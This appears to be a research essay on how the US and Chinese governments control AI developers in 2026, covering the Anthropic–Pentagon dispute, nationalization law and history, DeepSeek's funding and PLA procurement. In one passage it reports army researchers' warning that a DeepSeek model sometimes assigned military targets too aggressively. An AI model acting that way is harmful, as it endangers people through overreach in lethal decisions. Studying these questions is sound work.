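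In late June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. A request doesn't need a legal basis, so OpenAI had nothing to challenge in court and the government did not have to justify itself to a judge. Two weeks earlier, a competitor had withdrawn two new models from all its customers to comply with an order. That probably made the request harder to refuse, though OpenAI may have agreed with it anyway.

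### Who needed whom

Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in a war, because the Pentagon and its contractors ran their own copies. Musk, by contrast, could refuse coverage to Ukraine because SpaceX ran the satellites. Anthropic could still withhold the next model. That pressure works slowly, but models improve so fast that an old one soon becomes a handicap.

The government could withhold a contract that hardly mattered to Anthropic's revenue, but it could also frighten the company's other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had reason to estimate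 high because it was suing over the harm, and nobody saw the full effect of the widest ban because Lin's order in March stopped it within a month. Some of the publicity helped Anthropic. Harris and Cho note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, while some users deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

Each side could refuse the other's terms because the government had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers. The courts then took away the government's strongest threat, the ban on all dealings with military contractors, and left it with a narrower one that costs Anthropic much less.

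Mythos was harder to replace. In April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it, and according to news reports, the NSA and NASA started to use it. Lin thought this made no sense if officials really believed Anthropic might poison its software. MeriTalk reported a related argument from the former officials who backed the rehearing, that the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos shows the drawbacks of excluding the company.

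The government's conduct is easier to defend than its critics suggest. Using a model to look for software flaws, where analysts can check what it finds, is much less risky than relying on it in combat. Blanche's statement also covered only sensitive systems. But neither point explains Michael's email of 4 March. He was ready to sign a contract with a company that his department had declared a national-security risk the day before, which suggests that the label was at least partly a bargaining tool.

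### What other developers learned

Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, which counts as manipulation under the D.C. ruling. The government has conceded that Claude's technology is no riskier than its competitors', so a defense secretary could probably use the same reasoning against any of these developers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection is also a supply chain risk. A developer that sells to the military can now expect trouble if it insists on a safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. The former officials warned that this would discourage companies from building safeguards at all.

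Developers also learned that one of them could refuse the government and keep growing. But Anthropic's private sales were growing unusually fast, and a smaller company might not have survived until the first injunction.

OpenAI says its agreement for classified networks excludes mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. That is awkward for the Pentagon, because those are roughly Anthropic's two exceptions. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon may have objected to Anthropic's public stand, or to its insistence on interpreting the limits itself. If the exclusions only repeat what the law already forbids, OpenAI made a concession that Anthropic had refused to make. Amodei took the second view in a leaked memo to his staff, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he wrote it within hours of losing the Pentagon's business.

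Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting it at the D.C. Circuit, as did technology trade associations. The two companies had more to lose than their employees did, because they had their own agreements with the Pentagon.

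## How could a government take over an AI developer, and would it work?

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions, but never carried out the threat. If he had, the government would have gained some control over Anthropic's work, but investors would still have owned the company. Strict nationalization, where the state takes ownership, is the most extreme form of government takeover.

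| Step | What the government gains | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | Knowledge of what a model can do before release | Voluntary access under the June 2026 order |
| Security rules | A say in who can reach the weights and how the developer protects them | Clearances for people who work on classified contracts |
| Priority orders | First call on a company's products or computing | Hegseth's threat to Anthropic, February 2026 |
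| Influence over leadership | A say in who runs the company | President Trump's part in Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia, November 2026 |
| Operational control | Direction of daily work, while the owners keep their title | Railroads, 1917–20 |
| Seizure | Ownership of the company or the technology | Atomic energy, from 1946 |

A government can skip steps. The Commerce Department stopped two of Anthropic's models in June without having any say in who ran the company.

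### What American law allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several powers in the Act that people often confuse. One lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers report on training and safety tests, but Trump later rescinded that order. Another lets the government require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software.

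The act also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government rationed metals this way in the Korean War and redirected medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, finds that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea, so courts have said little about its limits.

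The main doubt is whether the government can demand something the company does not already sell. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contract clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons, officials would call this the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would answer that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the question is close but that the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

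The government would find it harder to defend a demand to retrain Claude so that it stops refusing certain tasks, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Courts are also wary when officials claim vast powers under unclear laws, and Anthropic could argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects. A company that defies a valid order risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and sue at once.

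Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and when Rozenshtein wrote, they had been extended through September 2026. None of them lets the government seize a company. The original act let the president requisition property, but that part lapsed in 1953.

President Truman still had the requisition power in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. His lawyers thought it too slow, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills without relying on any statute. The companies' presidents kept running them for the government. The owners sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.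 Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later courts. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who seized an AI developer without a new law would probably be in a weak position too. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets him take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces, but it covers articles and materials, and a developer could argue that a model is neither.

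Congress could change this. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

The government would also have to pay for any developer it seized, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, usually market value, when it takes private property. A developer worth $1 trillion would cost about as much as a year of US defence spending. Courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the taking itself, so the government could not lower the price by announcing the seizure early. It could still pay less if earlier measures had frightened investors, but the owners would spend years in court arguing about which of those measures were part of the taking. Ordinary regulation is far cheaper, because the government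 rarely has to compensate a company for a rule that lowers its value.

### Railroads and atomic energy

In late 1917, American railroads were failing to move war supplies. Loaded freight cars had piled up near the eastern ports, and the competing companies could not easily pool their equipment, partly because of antitrust law. At the end of December, President Wilson took control of most of the network under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime. Congress then guaranteed the owners a yearly payment equal to their average operating income over three earlier years.

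Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the railroads as a single system, with shared cars and terminals. Most managers and workers kept their jobs, and the workers got higher wages. Traffic moved better, but costs rose faster than freight rates and the government lost more than $1 billion. The rail unions wanted public ownership to continue after the war, but Congress returned the lines to their owners in March 1920, under tighter regulation.

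The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further. It gave a civilian commission ownership of fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it, barred private patents on atomic weapons, and made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it. The government expropriated little, because it had paid for the technology. It still relied on contractors to do the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Many leading scientists had left Los Alamos after the war.

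The American monopoly on the bomb ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with help from spies inside the wartime project. The act also cut off Britain, a partner in that project, which then built a bomb by itself. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence.

Both cases worked partly because private managers and engineers were willing to carry on. Railroad technology also changed slowly, so two years of government management did not make the trains obsolete. AI changes much faster, and a developer that made no progress for two years would have little of value left.

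### The measures of 2026

On paper, the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), belongs on the lowest step. It requires agencies to build a secret test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

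The order also rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's models. This did not contradict the order, because the exclusion covers only that section of the order and the department relied on export law.

Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer could decline to take part, an obvious gap. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in a law firm note, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or be included among the trusted partners. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access whatever the order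 provides.

The next agreement came on 29 September, when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as reflecting a preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The White House was considering making the terms binding.

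Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating AI. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models. It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

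Officials met the six signatories again on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will stop its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

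The companies hire the auditors, and their own directors judge the results. This gives the government less control than Parliament gained over the East India Company in 1773, when ministers at least received copies of its dispatches. But the deadlines give the government something specific to ask about in February, when the task force's recommendations are due. A company that has missed its deadlines will be in a weak position to argue against a law.

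### Nvidia's chief executive

The government's influence over a company's leadership went furthest at the chip designer Nvidia. Its board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November after press reports about his private relationships, including one with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's government denies that she was a spy. On 17 November the chairman announced that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors to Reinstate Jensen*.

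In between, the White House campaigned for Huang's return. Hindustan Times' *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* describes 48 hours in which Trump, Vance and other officials passed on assurances from Attorney General Todd Blanche, and calls the effort unprecedented. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "And I convinced them." Nvidia confirmed that input from senior officials had satisfied its board that Huang's return posed no risk to national security.

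No official used a legal power. The directors needed to know whether Huang was a security risk, and only the government could give them an authoritative answer. Officials could probably have kept him out just as easily by staying silent.

It is hard to tell how much difference Trump made. Nvidia's shares had fallen by roughly 30% since the resignation, which gave the directors a strong reason to reverse it anyway, and Trump said the fall had made them easier to persuade. He did affect who ran a strategic company, but Huang, the man he helped restore, already had a good deal of influence over him. Huang is a friend of Trump's and had successfully lobbied the administration to allow some chip sales to China.

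### Forecasts and proposals

The best-known forecast of a takeover is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the US government to be running a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private laboratories cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave a start-up in charge of a technology that could decide wars. He compared the project to the Manhattan Project, but thought companies might join more or less voluntarily and work with the government much as Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. The government has not announced such a project, though his dates have not yet passed.

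Others expect soft nationalization, in which the government keeps adding controls and the companies stay private. The argument is that officials can get most of what they want through tests, contracts, export rules and security requirements. These cost much less than buying companies worth trillions of dollars, and they preserve the competition that produced the technology. The Cairo Review holds this view and thinks that the process has already begun. It lists four things that could push Washington further:

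- a model with plainly dangerous abilities
- a major advance that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a Chinese breakthrough

Events in 2026 fit this forecast better than they fit Aschenbrenner's. But if a voluntary test, an export licence and a president's phone call all count as soft nationalization, it is hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong, other than the government seizing a developer or generally pulling back.

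Some people want a formal partnership between the government and AI developers. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Private companies would have done much of the development under multi-year contracts, and their supplies would have had the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Congress tried a related structure in 1962, when it created Comsat, a private satellite company, and had the president appoint three of its fifteen directors.

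Calls for public ownership, such as Senator Sanders's bill or Schneier on Security's plan for failing developers, mostly have other aims than beating China.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues argue against combining Western AGI development into a single project. Doing so would end the race among Western developers, but it might alarm China and speed up the race between countries. A single project might be easier to guard, but it would also attract more determined spies. They are unsure of the net effect on racing and security. They oppose a single project because it would concentrate power, since whoever controlled it would face no commercial rivals and little outside scrutiny.

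Their argument also applies to the military. The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic in 2026 because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had comparable models. With a single national project, a government that fell out with its scientists would have no other developer to turn to.

### Would seizure work?

A government could probably get a developer's existing model by taking over the company, but getting the next model would be harder. The weights are files that it could copy with a court order and the developer's passwords. Stopping a release is even easier, as the June order demonstrated, and does not require ownership.

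jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former engineer at a frontier developer, works through how a forced takeover might go wrong. A captured model would fall behind the best available within about three months, so the government would soon need a new one. No complete recipe for training one exists. Researchers choose settings partly by hunch and often can't explain why an experiment succeeded, and much of what they know sits in the habits of particular teams.

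The researchers can leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are already rich enough not to need the job. The government can take over a laboratory's buildings and contracts, but it can't make a civilian researcher stay, much as it could not compel Bethlehem's managers to build ships in the First World War. It may not be able to replace those who leave by offering high pay. jhallard points out that Meta hired leading researchers on enormous pay packages and, by early 2026, had not caught up with the best American developers. Secrecy rules would shrink the workforce further, because many staff are foreign citizens who would struggle to get clearances.

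Access to computing power is another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines, so a government that seized either company would take on its leases and debts. Their commitments to buy computing run to tens of billions of dollars or more. Officials would have to keep paying or use priority orders to make Microsoft, Amazon and the other owners supply the machines. Google's laboratory would come with its own chips, but it is so entangled with the rest of the company that separating it could take years.

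jhallard imagines a spiral in which staff slow down and leave, investors withdraw, the government bails the company out, and the bailout's rules slow it further, until the state controls a developer that is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment with invented details, and it assumes an unwilling company in peacetime. In the Second World War many of the best physicists chose to work for the government because they feared a German bomb. A comparable fear of China, or of AI itself, might keep a good part of the staff in place.

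The objection about staff also depends on how much of the research people still do. If AI systems come to do most of it, as the dominance camp expects, more of the know-how will be in the weights and data centres, and seizure will become more practical. That is also when a government would most want to try it.

### What a threat can do

Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Baker makes the same point about the Defense Production Act generally, that the possibility of the government having a power may be enough to settle a matter in private consultation.

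A company's simplest response is to comply early. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after Anthropic had received an order. Companies can also lobby for a milder version of what they fear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, according to Fortune (2026), understandably, since it ruled out compulsory licensing under its scheme. They accepted auditors by signing the September accord while the White House was still deciding whether to impose binding rules. They may also believe in the audits, and most had already asked for some kind of oversight.

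Moving assets abroad is harder. In 1940 the Dutch electrical firm Philips kept its American business out of German hands by placing it in a trust, and moved its legal seat to Curaçao, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. A copy of a model's weights is much easier to move than a factory, but Philips had its own government's approval to escape an invader. An American developer would need Washington's permission to export anything Washington chose to control, and its investors, cloud providers and most of its chips would still be American. It is more realistic that researchers would take jobs abroad, or that new data centres would be built in other countries. Trump had this kind of loss in mind when he told CNBC that China might have recruited Huang to run Huawei.

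Foreign customers can leave more easily. The Cairo Review warns that each new American control makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to buyers who fear that Washington will cut them off.

Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms and kept growing, so threats do not always work and may do less damage than jhallard fears. But the threat of compulsion lasted only a few days, so investors never had to estimate what a developer would be worth if the government seriously intended to take it.

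## How do China's relations with its AI firms differ?

When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, the company refused and sued. No Chinese AI developer is known to have done anything similar. Most of China's leading developers are private companies, including the internet giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and younger firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But the Communist Party and the government, which scholars often treat together as the party-state, can influence private companies in ways that Washington cannot.

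### How the party-state steers private firms

The Chinese Communist Party's rules call for a party unit wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to provide for its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private firm, the committee has no formal vote on business. It passes on policy and learns what the firm is doing, and its secretary is often an executive, as at ByteDance, where a vice-president held the post. The party gets information and some influence through these committees, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular one steers the company or only runs study sessions.

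The best-documented golden share is also in a ByteDance company. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that held licences for ByteDance's main Chinese apps. The Financial Times later reported that, under the subsidiary's charter, the state shareholder appoints one of three directors. That director has a say over strategy, investment, mergers, profits, and the choice and pay of top executives, and can appoint the person in charge of censoring content.

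The golden share gives the state control of content but only information and influence on other matters, because its one director out of three can be outvoted. It also applies to only one subsidiary. ByteDance says that it needed a state shareholder to obtain a news licence and that the stake does not affect its business abroad. In 2023 the regulator's fund took a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary.

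State investment funds buy larger stakes. The best known, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund or "Big Fund", has financed the country's largest chipmaker, SMIC. Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026) notes that companies in the fund's portfolio have tended to gain state-linked customers and regulatory protection. That gives the fund influence, but it controls a company only if its shares carry enough votes.

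Registration gives the state much firmer control. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could sway public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and at most 5% of a set it should answer. The state therefore decides whether these services can be released, and it learns something about each model. But the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally. They also mainly cover forbidden content, while the voluntary American tests of June 2026 cover cyberattacks.

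Procurement and subsidies give the state only influence over a firm, because the firm can turn them down. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of computing vouchers, which companies can use to pay part of their data-centre bills. Some provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips.

Guidance on buying foreign chips is harder to ignore. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that Beijing has tried to limit AI laboratories' use of foreign chips, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run their models on more domestic ones. Following the guidance can delay a firm's work. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek tried, but the training runs kept failing, so it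 went back to Nvidia chips for training and released the model late.

The state can also stop people from leaving the country. According to press reports in early 2025, officials advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek held some employees' passports. The US government has no comparable direct control over civilian researchers. Travel restrictions keep know-how inside China, but they can't make researchers productive or stop them from joining a Chinese competitor.

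### The campaign against internet companies

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to sell shares in what would have been the largest stock offering in history. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale two days before trading was due to start.

In April 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. That June the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, reportedly after the Cyberspace Administration had suggested waiting. Within days the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. Both companies publicly accepted their penalties. In January 2023 Ant Group announced that Jack Ma's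 share of its votes would fall from more than half to about 6%.

The state did all this without nationalizing any of the companies. It used a listing rule, competition law and a data-security review, and each worked faster than an American court would normally allow.

The campaign contributed to a loss of more than $1 trillion in Chinese technology companies' market value, along with the pandemic, higher interest rates and American threats to expel Chinese firms from US exchanges. Investors became warier of Chinese start-ups, and large firms cut staff. The effect on AI is less clear. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies had no comparable public product, but other American companies were also caught unprepared. Chinese developers then caught up quickly. The campaign showed that Beijing could humble its largest companies, but it did not lead them to produce better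 technology.

Since then the government has courted private business. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met a group of entrepreneurs that included Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A law promoting the private economy took effect that May. The Cairo Review interprets the attention Chinese policy documents give to pay, movement between firms and research institutes, and access to computing as a sign of anxiety. On this reading, officials know that a state takeover could drive away the researchers who made a company valuable.

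### DeepSeek and state money

DeepSeek, the company Beijing now has most reason to look after, developed with little help from it. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, DeepSeek long rejected outside capital but changed course in 2026 to pay for computing and better employee benefits.

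In May 2026 Exame reported that the Big Fund was negotiating to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round, and suggested that the company might soon become a state project. Instead, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, who then controlled 89.5% of the company, led the round himself, supplying about 20 billion of roughly 51 billion yuan. Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan and companies linked to the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. A national AI investment fund also took part. Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) and Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026) both emphasise that Liang kept control.

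DeepSeek set out to raise another 50 billion yuan in the autumn and raised about twice that, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). Registry records list the state telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

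The terms favoured Liang. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that the round raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. State investors provided more than a fifth of the money, which works out at about 3.4% of the company. The national-level fund got votes, but most outside investors did not. The new investors hold their shares through a partnership that Liang runs. They received limited information and had almost no room to negotiate, and some state investors stayed out because of the structure.

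The investment in DeepSeek looks more like Liang choosing his investors than the government taking over his company. The investors included state bodies, and many of them accepted terms that a private fund might have refused. But the state's main powers over DeepSeek do not depend on owning shares. The company has to register its public services, and officials can influence which chips it buys and whether its staff travel. It is also preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, the exchange that stopped Ant's listing.

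### What military–civil fusion amounts to

Military–civil fusion is a policy for drawing civilian firms and universities into military development, to give the army civilian technology and make its state suppliers compete. The policy exists because the two sectors were separate. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi made fusion central to his defence policy. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, but its goals have changed little.

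The best evidence on the results comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, awarded in 2023 and 2024. "AI-related" includes everything from language software to drones and simulators. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which the study examines the 338 that won at least two.

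| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either other group, but only about a quarter of the money. State-owned firms and research institutions with defence ties took eleven of the top fifteen places. The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, while iFlytek Digital, the most successful company reporting no state ownership, won 20.

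These private suppliers are mostly small firms founded after 2010, and few build large AI models. They won about 61% of the contracts they bid for, nearly the same as the state firms' 63%, which suggests some competition. But each notice lists only the three best bids, so the true success rates are probably lower. The contracts were also small. Those with a listed price total $535.5 million over two years, less than the combined $800 million ceiling of the Pentagon's four AI contracts in July 2025.

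The study can't cover secret purchases, which probably include the most important ones. It classifies firms by what they reported about themselves, and some of those it counts as private have close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, for example, sold the army a combat drone, one of the first known sales of a complete weapon by a firm that was not state-owned. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company, and two provincial-level governments invested in it.

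Newer studies look at large language models. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of army requests for AI to help with command, surveillance and targeting, though these do not show what the army received. McFaul and Bresnick have found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui requested a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the Chinese state does not build the country's best models, so its army depends on commercial laboratories much as the Pentagon does.

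The army does not usually need to go through the laboratory, however, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and other firms adapt them. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of army procurement documents from a six-month period that called for DeepSeek-based tools, and private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, 100 Trust, is from Shanxi province and builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips. Cheung and Lau suggest that private firms adapt faster than cautious state enterprises.

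According to Taipei Times (2025), Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind its report, but saw a dozen that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Dozens of documents are very few for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Some Chinese officers also have doubts about the technology. Researchers at an army academy warned that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

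These documents do not show whether DeepSeek itself works for the army. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that the company had willingly helped Chinese military and intelligence operations, but did not publish the evidence. In October 2026 Washington banned DeepSeek from federal agencies' systems. For most of the uses in the procurement documents, the army would not need the company's help or consent, because DeepSeek has published its models' weights. An American contractor using Meta's Llama is in the same position. Anthropic could bargain over Claude because it had not published the weights.

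### One actor or many?

Some analysts think China's firms and government are effectively one actor. They cite party committees, military–civil fusion and a 2017 law requiring organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. According to The Cairo Review, Americans often conclude from this evidence that Beijing has already nationalized its AI laboratories in all but name.

Others see a party-state whose agencies disagree, and companies that bargain with them. Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) describes top leaders delegating to agencies that do little for long periods, then compete to act once the leaders signal displeasure. This fits the campaign of 2020–22 well. Agencies that had left firms alone for years all acted against them at once, until the damage made the leadership retreat. Ministries also want different things from AI developers. Officials promoting the chip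 industry want them to buy from Huawei, while officials who want better models have reason to let them use Nvidia. Provinces compete to attract the same companies, so a developer that dislikes one city's terms can try another's.

The Cairo Review takes the second view and calls the Chinese approach "state steering". It finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, are deeply involved in the military industry. That is fairly accurate for DeepSeek, but iFlytek is an exception. iFlytek develops language models and helped build police voice-recognition systems. It sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but its executives were among the new owners.

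The two sides disagree mostly about what would happen if a firm refused an important request. If it would have to give way, occasional bargaining over chips or investors does not make it independent. Evidence from before 2023 favours the view that a firm would have to give way, since Ma lost control of Ant after a single speech. But no AI developer has publicly tested the state since then, and the lack of open conflict could reflect fear, agreement or quiet compromise.

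The Cairo Review lists conditions under which Beijing might take tougher measures. The first is a laboratory that becomes indispensable but resists state guidance on military or security uses. Anthropic did almost exactly this in the United States in 2026. The other conditions are a serious safety or political incident, a crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough while China relied on firms whose aims differed from the state's, and leading laboratories moving too much of their computing abroad. Even then, the Cairo Review expects Beijing to use licensing, more party involvement and compulsory access before any formal seizure.

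### Are the two countries converging?

Most of the steps that Washington has taken since 2025 to gain a say over strategic companies have a rough Chinese counterpart.

| Means of control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 9.9% of Intel; none known in a frontier developer | State funds and state firms among DeepSeek's investors, mostly without votes |
| Golden share | US Steel, with vetoes over moving or closing plants | 1% of ByteDance and Alibaba subsidiaries; at ByteDance, a director and control of content |
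| Presence inside the firm | Occasional former officials on boards | Party committees |
| Release of models | Voluntary tests; an 18-day licensing order in June 2026 | Compulsory registration for most public services |
| Military supply | Direct contracts with frontier developers | Contractors adapt published models; direct contracts go mainly to other firms |
| Chips | Export limits on sales to China | Guidance against foreign chips; subsidies for domestic ones |
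| Staff | Security clearances; brief limits on foreign employees' access to models | Travel limits |
| Leadership | President Trump's call in August 2025 for Intel's Lip-Bu Tan to resign | Jack Ma's loss of control over Ant |
| Firm's means of resistance | Lawsuits, public statements, lobbying | Private bargaining and lobbying |

The Cairo Review argues that Washington is moving towards strategic oversight while Beijing, which already had it, is becoming more selective. The claim holds up for ownership. Washington's golden share in US Steel gives it firmer control over production than Beijing's golden share in ByteDance gives it over business decisions, and Washington's stake in Intel is larger than the one the Chinese state recently bought in DeepSeek. The Pentagon also works more closely with frontier developers than the PLA is known to.

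The claim is much weaker when a company opposes what the government wants. Anthropic refused the defense secretary in public, won one of its two cases and kept growing. Its freedom had limits, but it never had to replace its chief executive or give up its restrictions. In China, Ma lost a share sale and control of his company because of his criticism. American developers have also helped shape the rules they follow. Congress, the courts and elections can all reverse a president's policy, whereas China's party committees do not change with elections.

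The two countries' relations with their AI firms could also converge because of how each government interprets the other's. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington would not let private values override national security. They concluded this before the California court ruled for Anthropic. American officials make similar inferences from Chinese party committees and army tenders. If each government plans as though the other already commands its developers, both have a reason to tighten control at home, whether or not they are right about each other.

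## Whose power is it when owners, chips and customers are spread across borders?

A firm can be tied to a country in at least four ways: it can register there, have owners there, keep computers and staff there, or sell to customers there. A Japanese company owns part of OpenAI, state funds from Singapore and the Gulf have invested in Anthropic, and both developers depend on chips from Taiwan. Yet American and Chinese officials tend to treat each other's AI developers as belonging to one country.

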